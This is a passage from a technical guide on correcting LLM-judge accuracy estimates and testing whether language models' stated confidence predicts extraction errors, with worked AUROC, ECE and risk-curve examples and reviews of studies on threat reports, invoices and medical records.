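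*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off for judges that score on a continuous scale. Learning how the judge's scores relate to human verdicts required far fewer labels than the formula did. But when the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differed from the share in the data being scored, the estimates were off by up to 0.14, while the formula's average bias stayed below 0.007.

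| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| People can check a random sample of the current batch | PPI++, or check accepted and rejected entries separately |
| Only an older sample exists, from the same extractor and the same kind of document | correction formula |
| The judge's r² with people is below 0.2 | human sample alone |
| Comparing two extractors | PPI++ with separate labels for each, on the same documents |
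| Reviewers chose entries as they went along | a method designed for adaptive sampling |

The last row matters because reviewers often follow up on entries that look suspicious. Most versions of PPI require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, though newer versions relax this. Most teams will find it easier to keep a separate random sample for the estimate and let reviewers pursue suspicious entries outside it.

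Whatever the correction method, readers need the uncorrected score and the size of the human-checked sample as well as the corrected score. The report for the example could read: "The judge accepted 80% of 10,000 entries. People checked 160 accepted and 40 rejected entries, chosen at random. We estimate that 72.5% of all entries are correct (95% interval: 67.6% to 77.4%)."

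## Asking a model for its confidence and testing what it predicts

A corrected score can show that 27.5% of a batch of 10,000 entries is wrong, but not which ones. The extractor's stated confidence might show which. If its wrong entries came with lower confidence than its right ones, people could check the low-confidence entries and accept the rest. Asking for confidence takes one extra line in the prompt, but establishing what the numbers mean and whether they separate right entries from wrong ones takes more work.

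### What the number refers to

The Larkfield report contains the sentence "Larkfield expects the incident to cost $1.9 million." Suppose an extractor enters $1.9 million with a confidence of 90. If the 90 refers to whether the entry matches the text, it is too low, since the match is exact. It could instead refer to how firmly the source states the amount, and a company's forecast isn't very firm. It could also refer to whether the breach will cost $1.9 million, which nobody can learn from the report. A confidence number for the whole record might also refer to whether the record is complete. A prompt that only asks "How confident are you?" doesn't specify which meaning is intended, and the model may not use the same one each time.

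Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) define their confidence levels unusually clearly in *GeneReL*. They used Claude models to extract 13,710 interactions between genes from papers on thale cress, a small plant common in genetics research. An interaction is rated High confidence if the paper demonstrates it definitively by experiment, Medium if the evidence is indirect, and Low if the claim is speculative. The pipeline rated 90.2% of the interactions High and 0.3% Low. Park and colleagues warn that these levels reflect how firmly the paper states the claim and how faithfully the pipeline parsed it, not whether the interaction is biologically real.

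Even as a measure of faithful parsing, a High rating covers interactions of varying accuracy. People checked two samples of 100 High interactions and found about 90% accurate in a random sample, but only 69% among those missing from IntAct, a curated database. Accuracy was lower in the second sample mostly because more of the gene names failed the check. Nobody checked a sample of Medium or Low interactions, so we don't know whether High ones are any more accurate.

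For most extraction projects, confidence is most useful when it means the chance that the entry is right under the schema's rules, because people can test that against the document. The prompt should state this meaning, for example, "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that a careful reader of this report would accept this value for this field."

Confidence scores on entries can't reveal omitted facts, because an omitted fact has no entry to score. The Larkfield extractor could give all eight of its entries a 99 and still have a coverage of 0.60. A prompt can also ask for confidence in each null, such as the likelihood that the report doesn't name an investigating firm. That helps with fixed fields but not with lists. If "data taken" contains "names" but omits "insurance numbers", the omission has no null to score.

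### Ways of asking

A user can ask the model for one confidence score per record or one per field. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, point out that if a response contains four claims and three are right, a reader can't tell which claim to doubt from a confidence of 0.7 for the whole response. They split each response into short claims and score each one. An extraction schema already divides each record into fields, so asking for a score per field is easy.

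Record-level and field-level confidence also can't be compared directly. A record is right only if all its fields are, so a confidence of 95 in a ten-field record is a much stronger claim than a confidence of 95 in each of its fields.

With most prompts, the model gives its answer and confidence together. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, have the model write its answer on one line and a whole number on the next. Asking for confidence afterwards takes a second call. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this call gives the model the question again and its earlier answer, and the model picks one of ten labels from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). If the second call also includes the document, this is close to using the extractor as its own judge.

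One can also ask a model for its confidence before it answers, which *Position* (2026) treats as a test of whether a model can predict its own performance. For extraction, this can only show how hard the field looks, because the confidence is the same whether the model then enters 3,100 patients or 48,200.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small open models on 524 trivia questions. Five of the models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly when the prompt asked for confidence as a percentage, but fewer than 5% when it asked for one of ten confidence labels. The wording of the label prompt is probably the cause. It asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, almost word for word as in *Causal Evidence*, but Cacioli placed this instruction before the model had given an answer. The result is therefore only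 weak evidence against labels, but it is a good reason to test whether a confidence prompt affects the extraction itself.

Anchors define what the numbers on a confidence scale mean. Dai and Wang anchor only the ends of the scale, with 0 as "no confidence at all" and 100 as "absolute certainty", so the model isn't told what a 70 means. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses a full rubric for the confidence number, then adds a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past and a request to argue for both possible answers before choosing.

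Hsiao tested these prompts on judges that decided, among other things, whether a text was faithful to its source. With the additions, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Newer models such as GPT-5.2 lost little accuracy under the longer prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4o lost more. But because the warning is the same for every item, it can lower a model's stated confidence to a more realistic level without helping the model identify its mistakes.

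A prompt can also ask for several candidate values, each with its own confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which the confidences of such candidates often added up to more than 100%. Suppose an extractor gives 48,200 a confidence of 90% and 3,100 a confidence of 80%. Only one of them can be the number of people affected, so these confidences are too high. Dividing each by their sum gives 53% and 47%. This nearly even split is a useful warning that 48,200 alone, with a confidence of 90%, wouldn't have given.

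### Why the numbers bunch near the top

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to the word "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), these probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. However, they are different from stated confidence, and many commercial models don't give users access to them.

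*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models trained on human feedback write out their confidence as a number, that number can be better calibrated than the model's word probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) compared many ways of asking for confidence and found persistent miscalibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes both papers and notes that even the models Tian and colleagues tested were overconfident when asked in the simplest way. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026), Xiong and colleagues also found that calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

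The seven small models in Cacioli's trivia test show how extreme the overconfidence can be. On average, they gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, although five of them got between 24% and 41% of the questions wrong. Two never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

Larger models also tend to repeat a few confidence values. Dai and Wang tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of the confidence numbers. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

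Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran a test closer to extraction. Six flagship models each answered 41 questions about financial documents three times, stating a confidence with every answer. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence that high, and 95% of those were right, compared with 69% of its other 26.

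So two leading models of the same period can differ a lot in how informative their stated confidence is. The exact figures are less certain because Sánchez's grader sometimes rejected correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". These rejections may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent overconfidence.

Stated confidences bunch together partly because models favor certain numbers. When Dai and Wang asked for a confidence between 0 and 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five, although only about 20% of the available values are. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers crowded closer to 100 instead of spreading over the new range.

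Training is another likely cause. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites the argument that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards a model for guessing instead of expressing doubt. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites evidence that training models to imitate examples tends to make their confidence calibrated, while training them on rewards makes them overconfident.

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when its internal activations contain information about whether the answer is right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency*, Cacioli studied Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that gave nearly every trivia answer a confidence close to 100. A simple classifier that read Gemma's activations separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did.

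Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better confidence numbers. The target for each question was the percentage of ten attempts that the model got right. Cacioli first trained it only on questions it usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high, and its stated numbers became less informative than before. After Cacioli added questions it usually got wrong, the model used only two values, 5 and 95. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95 and 22% of those it rated 5. This was a big improvement, but the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that later training on confidence works better if the model first learns to use a broad spread of numbers.

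If an extractor gets 97% of fields right, its stated confidence should be close to 97% for most of them. Overconfidence is worst when the task is hard and stated confidence stays high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma 3 4B was right 16% of the time in one comparison, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 78 percentage points. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the model's word probabilities.

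### Ranking and calibration

A confidence number can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks right entries above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely it matches the actual rate of correctness. If the number is well calibrated, about 90% of the entries with a confidence of 90 are right.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct entry has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Entries are sorted into groups with similar confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

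Suppose an extractor returns ten entries. It gives five of them a confidence of 95 and the other five a confidence of 90, and four entries in each group are right. The eight right entries and two wrong ones form 16 right-wrong pairs. The right entry has the higher confidence in four pairs and the lower confidence in four, and the other eight are ties, so AUROC is (4 + 8 × 0.5)/16, or 0.5. Both groups are 80% right, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, and ECE is their average, 0.125.

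If all ten entries get an 80 instead, ECE drops to 0 because 80% of them are right, but AUROC is still 0.5 and the scores are useless for finding the errors. If every right entry gets a 99 and every wrong one a 98, AUROC is 1 and a reviewer could find both errors by checking only the entries below 99, but ECE rises to about 0.20.

| Confidence given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
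| 95 or 90, unrelated to correctness | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.176 |
| 80 for every entry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 99 if right, 98 if wrong | 1 | 0.20 | 0.192 |

The Brier score, the main measure in *ConfidenceBench*, is the average squared difference between the confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which is 1 for a right entry and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but here it gives the worst score to the only confidence values that would help a reviewer. AUROC is the more useful measure to look at first when deciding which entries to check.

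ECE also depends on how the entries are grouped. With ten equal groups, the 98s and 99s share a group, and the ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.19. The difference can be larger with real data. Using the same GPT-5.2 answers to one set of questions, Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 with groups of equal width and 0.051 with groups of equal size.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. With a few hundred checked entries, a developer can find, for example, that entries scored 95 are right 80% of the time, and relabel them as 80. Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard version of this, to a small Mistral model's scores on trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010, but AUROC stayed at 0.621. Relabelling can't improve the ranking if it keeps the numbers in the same order, and it can't separate entries with the same number.

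In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving and to estimate its chances on each. Of the 87 problems that counted, it solved 9, or 10%, while its average estimate was 62%. The estimates were badly calibrated (ECE 0.513) but ranked the problems fairly well (AUROC 0.714). It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so the estimates would have been some help in deciding which problems to work on.

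With only nine successes, the 95% interval for that AUROC runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In extraction, errors rather than successes are the rare outcome. If 10 of 200 checked entries are wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval from about 0.56 to 0.84.

Bunching at the top of the confidence scale limits how high AUROC can go. In Cacioli's trivia test, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and most of the separation between right and wrong answers came from the few answers rated below the top. For Gemma 3 4B, AUROC was 0.55, compared with up to 0.84 for the classifier that read the model's activations.

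The same limit shows that some of Dai and Wang's figures must be wrong. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to 68% of its answers, and those answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall (79% against 78%). Even if it had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could have been at most about 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Their main recommendation, to use a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, rests on fairly small gains in a related measure of ranking. It is easy to try but needs confirmation. Their finding that confidence numbers bunch together is better supported, since other studies found the same.

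### The risk curve

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, while a team usually has to choose one cut-off. A risk curve shows what each choice would cost. Sort the entries from the highest confidence to the lowest, accept them from the top down, and plot the share of wrong entries among those accepted. The horizontal axis is the automation rate, the share of entries accepted without human review. (Papers on this subject usually call it "coverage", which has nothing to do with whether a record is complete.)

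For the ten entries above, the curve for the 99s and 98s stays at 0% error until the automation rate reaches 80%, then climbs to 20%. The curve for the 95s and 90s is flat at 20%, because even the five entries at 95 include one error. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error over all automation rates, so lower is better. It depends on how many entries are wrong, so an easy set of documents will give a low area even if the confidence numbers are useless. The area is therefore only suitable for comparing signals on the same entries.

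The curve also clearly shows when the numbers are too bunched to use. If 97% of 10,000 entries have the same confidence, a team can review the 300 entries below it or all 10,000, but it can't choose the 2,000 most doubtful ones. A team can catch this early by counting the values before computing anything else. Cacioli rejects a set of confidence numbers outright if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the numbers fall on the same side of 50.

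### When a judge decides which entries are right

All of these measures require someone to mark each entry right or wrong. People are slow at this, so a language model can judge the entries instead, and the test becomes whether the extractor's confidence predicts the judge's scores. The judge's errors can then make that confidence look more or less predictive than it is.

Random errors in the judge's scores make a real link between confidence and quality look weaker. If the judge gives graded scores, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the judge's reliability. Reliability here is the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences in quality. With a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.28. Running the judge twice and comparing the scores overstates its reliability, because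 consistent errors appear in both runs.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the effect on AUROC for yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the confidence numbers, their result simplifies to:

apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + r − 1)

Here a is the share of accepted entries that are really right, and r is the share of rejected entries that are really wrong.

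The judge in the worked example of score correction has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. When it accepts 80% of the entries, a is 0.86 and r is 0.82, so a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.70. If the extractor is right 97% of the time, most of the judge's rejections are false alarms. Then r falls to 0.27, and the same true AUROC appears as 0.58. A team could easily conclude that its best extractor's confidence numbers are worthless when the judge's errors are causing the low AUROC.

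This kind of error pulls every AUROC towards 0.5, but with enough data it doesn't change which of two confidence signals scores higher.

Errors that the extractor and the judge share are more dangerous, because they can make confidence appear to predict accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose 80 of 100 entries are right, and the extractor gives a confidence of 95 to half of the right entries and half of the wrong ones, and 85 to the rest. The true AUROC is 0.5. The judge accepts all the right entries, but it also accepts the 10 wrong ones at 95 because it misreads the same passages as the extractor, and rejects only the 10 wrong ones at 85. Measured against the judge's verdicts, AUROC is 0.78. In the Larkfield record, a 95 for the 3,100 patients would count as well-placed confidence if the judge accepted the entry too.

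Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence signals with seven ways of marking answers, and found that some of the signals and some of the marking methods shared a bias against longer answers. These marking methods counted the words an answer had in common with the reference. Under them, an answer's word count alone looked like a competitive measure of confidence, but it came last when a language model did the marking.

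They therefore recommend using a model as the judge, after checking it against people, but warn that using the same model to provide confidence in the answers and to mark them could inflate the result. The judge also shouldn't see the extractor's confidence, since a 95 next to an entry may influence its verdict. The best protection is to have people mark a random sample and also compute AUROC from their verdicts. If the AUROC from people's verdicts is much lower than the AUROC from the judge's, shared errors are the likely reason.

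### Easy fields and hard fields

Pooling different fields can make confidence look informative even when people do all the marking. Suppose an extractor gets the organisation right in 98 of 100 reports and always states a confidence of 98 for that field. It gets the expected cost right in 60 of 100 and always states 80. Confidence is constant within each field, so it can't separate right entries from wrong ones there, and AUROC is 0.5. If we pool the 200 entries, AUROC rises to 0.79 because the organisation field has both higher confidence and fewer errors.

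The pooled number correctly shows that costs need more checking than names. But a table of error rates by field would show the same thing without asking the model for its confidence, and neither would help a reviewer decide which of the 100 costs to check.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe a problem in research on whether models know what they know: a predictor of a model's correctness can do well using the question alone. If the model is good at science and bad at history, the predictor only has to recognize the subject. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier to guess. Seo and colleagues estimate how well the question alone predicts correctness and subtract that from the predictor's total performance. They studied predictors that read a model's internal states, but the same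 reasoning applies to stated confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* shows how much the choice of questions can affect a model's score. A quarter of its 200 questions are about things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best Brier scores and used the whole confidence scale, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score and mostly gave numbers near 25 or above 80. But a model can earn part of a good score by recognizing that a question is unanswerable, which is easier than spotting its own mistake in a calculation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues sensibly also report results by question type.

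Nulls can have the same effect in extraction. If 52 of a record's 56 fields are correctly empty, an extractor that gives nulls a confidence of 99 and filled fields a 90 will get a high AUROC as long as most of its errors are in the filled fields. Pooling several models is also risky. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average confidence differed widely and consistently between six frontier models, but for five of them, confidence was not a useful guide to which of the model's own answers were right. If the more confident models were also the more accurate ones, pooling all six would have produced a respectable AUROC.

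One can avoid this problem by computing AUROC separately for each field and each extractor, with null and filled entries kept apart, and averaging the results. Fields with few errors give unstable values, so it also helps to compare the pooled AUROC with a baseline that uses each field's past accuracy as the confidence for all its entries. In the example with names and costs, this baseline also scores 0.79, so the model's stated confidence does no better than past accuracy.

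## What tests of self-reported confidence have found

On extraction tasks, a model's stated confidence usually ranks entries somewhat better than chance, but it is often far too high to read as a probability. Its usefulness varies widely. In one test below, people could have found almost three quarters of the errors by checking a quarter of the entries. In another, one model's most confident entries were hardly more accurate than a random selection.

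### The threat-report audit

The largest test is Qian's audit of extractions from reports on cyberattacks. Qian fixed the prompts, scoring rules and pass marks before the evaluation. The models read 315 reports covering 354 attack campaigns and listed the groups behind the attacks, the software vulnerabilities they exploited, and the techniques they used. They gave each entry a confidence from 0 to 100. Qian mainly tested two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and used GPT-6.1-Sol as a stronger control.

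The models found most of the entities in the reference record, with recall between 0.81 and 0.99, but they also listed many that were not in it. On the test reports, GLM returned an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, while the reference never had more than two. Only 5% to 32% of entries were correct, depending on the model and the kind of entity. Yet average confidence was between 80 and a little over 90, and more than 97% of the confidence scores fell between 80 and 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and GPT-6.1-Sol, at 0.63 to 0.94, was no better than the cheap models.

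To test whether these numbers still rank correct entries above incorrect ones, Qian compared precision among the 30% of entries with the highest confidence to precision among all entries. The pass mark was a gain of 0.10. The table shows the gains from stated confidence and, for comparison, from two other ways of ranking the same entries: how often the report mentions the entity, and how many of five repeated runs returned it.

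| Model | Entity | Stated confidence, 93 test reports | Stated confidence, other 222 reports | Number of mentions, test reports | Agreement of five runs, test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | groups | +0.042 | +0.168 | +0.367 | +0.179 |
| DeepSeek | vulnerabilities | +0.063 | +0.022 | +0.084 | +0.118 |
| DeepSeek | techniques | +0.066 | +0.018 | −0.034 | +0.153 |
| GLM | groups | +0.319 | +0.328 | +0.340 | +0.225 |
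| GLM | vulnerabilities | +0.109 | +0.041 | +0.082 | +0.131 |
| GLM | techniques | +0.076 | +0.120 | −0.063 | +0.157 |

Qian gives no such gains for GPT-6.1-Sol's stated confidence.

Stated confidence clearly worked for GLM on groups, where precision rose from about 0.27 for all entries to about 0.59 for the most confident 30%. It clearly failed for DeepSeek on groups in the 93 test reports, where precision rose by only 0.042. That gain could easily be luck, since the precision of random 30% selections typically varied by 0.045. But on the other 222 reports, selecting by DeepSeek's confidence raised precision on groups by 0.168, which suggests that 93 reports are too few to settle the question.

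Stated confidence ranked vulnerabilities better than the small gains suggest, because only 5% to 6% of the vulnerabilities listed for the test reports were right. Even if the most confident 30% had contained every right one, its precision would have been at most 0.20, a gain of 0.12 to 0.14. GLM's gain of 0.109 is therefore close to the maximum. DeepSeek's gain of 0.063 means that its most confident 30% held roughly 60% to 70% of the right entries, about twice as many as a random 30% would. A fixed pass mark of 0.10 is much harder to reach when so few entries are right, and Qian's description of stated confidence as nearly useless for ranking seems too harsh here.

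However, stated confidence may have added little to a simple count of mentions. On groups, counting mentions did slightly better than GLM's confidence and far better than DeepSeek's. After Qian controlled for the number of mentions, DeepSeek's stated confidence no longer correlated with correctness, while GLM's confidence on groups still had a small correlation of 0.187. Counting fails for techniques, because the models return official names such as "Spearphishing Link" where the report describes a malicious link in an email. Stated confidence helped a little with techniques, but agreement across five runs helped more.

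### Were the models answering a different question?

The reference record lists only the main entities in each campaign. A report may also mention vulnerabilities from earlier attacks, and a model that lists those loses points for each one. If the models were rating how likely each name was to appear in the report, their confidence scores were about right.

To find out what the wrong entries were, Qian had language models label 360 of the entries and then weighted the results to represent the full set.

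| Kind of entry | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| Background mention, not part of this incident | 65.6% |
| Part of the incident, but not in the reference | 19.9% |
| Right | 10.0% |
| In the reference, but not part of the incident | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Qian presents these figures as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if the entries that matched the reference are included. Without those entries, background mentions make up about 75% of the false positives, entities missing from the reference about 23%, and unsupported entries a little over 1%. In both calculations, names taken from the wrong incident far outnumber invented ones.

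The narrow reference explains part of the overconfidence. Qian rescored the sample, counting any entity that belonged to the incident as correct, even if the reference didn't list it. The calibration error of agreement across five runs shrank in five of the six combinations of model and entity, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38.

Counting more entries as right brings accuracy closer to the models' stated confidence, but most of the gap remains. By the weighted shares above, the broader rule raises accuracy from about 13% to 30%, which is still 50 to 60 points below the average confidence. Qian's description of the overconfidence as unaffected by this change is therefore not exactly true.

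A narrower prompt might do more. When Qian asked for only the main entities, F1 for groups rose by 0.111 for DeepSeek and 0.167 for GLM, so the original prompt was part of the problem. F1 for vulnerabilities rose by only about 0.014. Qian did not measure confidence in this experiment, so we don't know whether the models' stated confidence would also have become more realistic.

Another weakness is that no person checked the labels. Two models from other companies labelled the 360 entries, and a third settled 36 disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.79 on whether an entity belonged to the incident, or 0.68 with the borderline cases included. But the extractors were bad at telling background from incident, and the labelling models may be too, so the exact shares are uncertain. The ECE figures and the gains in the first table come from the original reference, so they don't depend on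 these labels.

### One false sentence

Qian also tested whether confidence would fall when a report contained a falsehood, using 45 targets and only the two cheap models. Qian added one sentence saying that the attackers had used a different vulnerability. DeepSeek listed the false vulnerability in 95.6% of cases and GLM in all of them. In a similar test with a false organisation behind the attack, DeepSeek accepted it in 73.3% of cases and GLM in 95.6%. Average confidence in the false entities was 98.0 for DeepSeek and 85.6 for GLM, about the same as for true ones.

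Qian correctly concludes that confidence doesn't measure truth, but an extractor is meant to record what is in the document. If someone added "Larkfield later raised the number of patients to 60,000" to the Larkfield report, an extractor that returned 60,000 with high confidence would be working as intended. It has no way to detect that the sentence is false. Qian's result matters to anyone who treats a confident extraction as a fact about the world, but it has little bearing on whether confidence predicts extraction errors.

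A variation of the test gives stronger evidence against relying on stated confidence. The added sentence mentioned a vulnerability but explicitly said that it had nothing to do with the case, so listing it was clearly a misreading. GLM listed it in only 4.5% of cases, but DeepSeek did in 26.7%, with an average confidence of about 98. A reviewer who checked only DeepSeek's low-confidence entries would have missed nearly all of these errors.

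### The invoice comparison

Invoices are a simpler test because most fields have one right answer and there is no question of which incident a value belongs to. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o extract fields from business invoices and compared three signals on 267 invoices, for which 26.6% of the extractions were wrong. The first signal was the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 100, with each band of the scale described in the prompt. The second was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer, and the third was the agreement among five runs.

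| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Average error over all automation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| Token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Agreement of five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.138 |

With about 71 wrong fields, the 95% interval for the AUROC of stated confidence is roughly 0.62 to 0.76. Stated confidence is clearly better than chance, but its difference from token probability is far too small to distinguish from noise. The five runs scored higher, but even that lead is uncertain, and they cost five times as much.

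The last column is a better measure of practical value. Accepting fields in random order would give an average error of 0.266, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.04. Ranking by stated confidence falls about halfway between the two. Stated confidence is useful for deciding which fields to check first, but not good enough to accept fields unchecked if errors would be serious.

The cut-off also matters. Kumar first accepted every field with a confidence above 50, and all of them qualified. A team that picked this natural-looking cut-off without checking it against its own data would send nothing to review.

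The comparison pools 55 kinds of field, so part of the AUROC may only reflect that some kinds are harder than others. It also covers only one model, from 2024. Kumar's own method, a classifier trained on many signals, reached an AUROC of 0.928. Kumar also reports that it was 99.1% accurate on the 80% of fields it accepted. That can't be right, because only 73.4% of all fields were correct, which caps accuracy on the accepted fields at about 92%. The baseline figures show no such contradiction, but another team should repeat the measurements.

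### Medical records

Medicine has more tests than any other field, and some have favourable results. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B read reports on CT scans of the heart's arteries and record how narrowed each artery was, in six categories from 0% to 100%. They worded the confidence question unusually precisely, asking how confident the model was that its category was the correct interpretation of the text under the instructions. They asked separately how ambiguous the text was, and told the model to use the full range of the confidence scale.

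Radiologists had read the same reports and categorized 1,077 arteries. The model's category differed from theirs for 110 arteries, usually by one step. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.727 (interval 0.68 to 0.77) for detecting these errors, and the ambiguity rating had 0.729. Both are respectable for a single number that takes almost no extra work to obtain.

But a prediction that ignored the model's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.805. It used only the extracted category, the patient's calcium score (a measure of hardened deposits in the arteries) and which artery it was. Some categories are harder than others. In a slightly smaller set of the same arteries, the model was right on 97% of those with no narrowing but only 70% of those narrowed by 25% to 49%. Adding stated confidence to the prediction raised its AUROC to 0.825. This gain of 0.020 (interval 0.005 to 0.036)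 is probably real, but most of the information in the confidence numbers was already available from the type of case.

Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues also checked whether confidence predicted medical accuracy. Some patients later had an invasive examination of their arteries, which is more reliable than a CT scan. The two examinations disagreed in 29% of cases about whether an artery had a serious blockage, and none of the study's ten confidence measures did much to predict which cases these were. This would be expected if the measures reflect how well the model read the CT report rather than whether the scan was right. In a smaller group where both the extraction and the scan result could be checked, the model had extracted the CT report correctly for 38 of the 42 arteries where the examinations disagreed.

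Alzaid, Pergola and colleagues (2024) report stronger-looking results in *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence*, an older study that tested something different. They used GPT-4-Turbo to extract details of bowel cancers and checked 240 reports by hand. The AUROC of their confidence score ranged from 0.66 for the number of cancerous lymph nodes to 0.93 for lymph node status.

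That score is the average of five parts. The first is the share of 20 extraction runs that gave the same answer. The others measure how often a checking prompt, run 10 times, repeated its own output and how often it confirmed the answer. The checker also stated a confidence from 0 to 100, but as Alzaid and colleagues describe the calculation, only the consistency of that number counts. A checker that gave 60 ten times would score higher than one that alternated between 95 and 100. The study is therefore evidence for using repeated runs and a second check, which together take 30 calls per field, but it provides almost no evidence about asking a model how sure it is.

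Some of the study's AUROC values are also based on very few errors. Histologic grade (how abnormal the cancer cells look) had an AUROC of 0.72 and an accuracy of 99%, which means two or three errors in 240 reports. Lymph node status, the field with the best AUROC, had an accuracy of 61%, or more than 90 errors.

One of the most favourable results comes from *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the inputs for clinical risk scores, such as whether a patient with chest pain had a raised troponin level. Its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.014, which recalibration reduced to 0.002. But errors were again very rare, so the low ECE doesn't show that Haiku's confidence could identify them.

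A more useful test had a simulated clinician confirm the low-confidence values that could change a decision. The share of patients in the correct risk category rose from 99.4% to 99.7%, or by about four patients in 1,200, but the difference was not significant. A model from the same family as the extractor had written the notes, which probably made them easier to read than real ones.

*How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?* (Circo, 2026) gives the best evidence for stated confidence, even though it used a small model and a vague prompt. GPT-5-nano read 500 short descriptions of injuries from US emergency departments and chose the main body part from 26 codes. The prompt defined confidence only as a number from 0 ("completely unknown") to 1 ("absolute certainty"). The table groups Circo's results.

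| Stated confidence | Descriptions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 32 | 63% |
| above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 97 | 63% |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 132 | 90% |
| above 0.9 | 239 | 98% |

These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.82. Checking the 129 descriptions with a confidence of 0.8 or less would have found about 48 of the 66 errors, leaving an error rate of about 5% among the rest. Token probabilities were more overconfident. They were above 0.9 for 434 of the 500 descriptions, and 92% of those descriptions were right.

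However, answers with a confidence of 0.5 or less were right as often as those between 0.5 and 0.8, so a reviewer should treat everything up to 0.8 as one group instead of starting with the lowest scores. This was one run on one field, and the 0.8 cut-off comes from the same 500 descriptions, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

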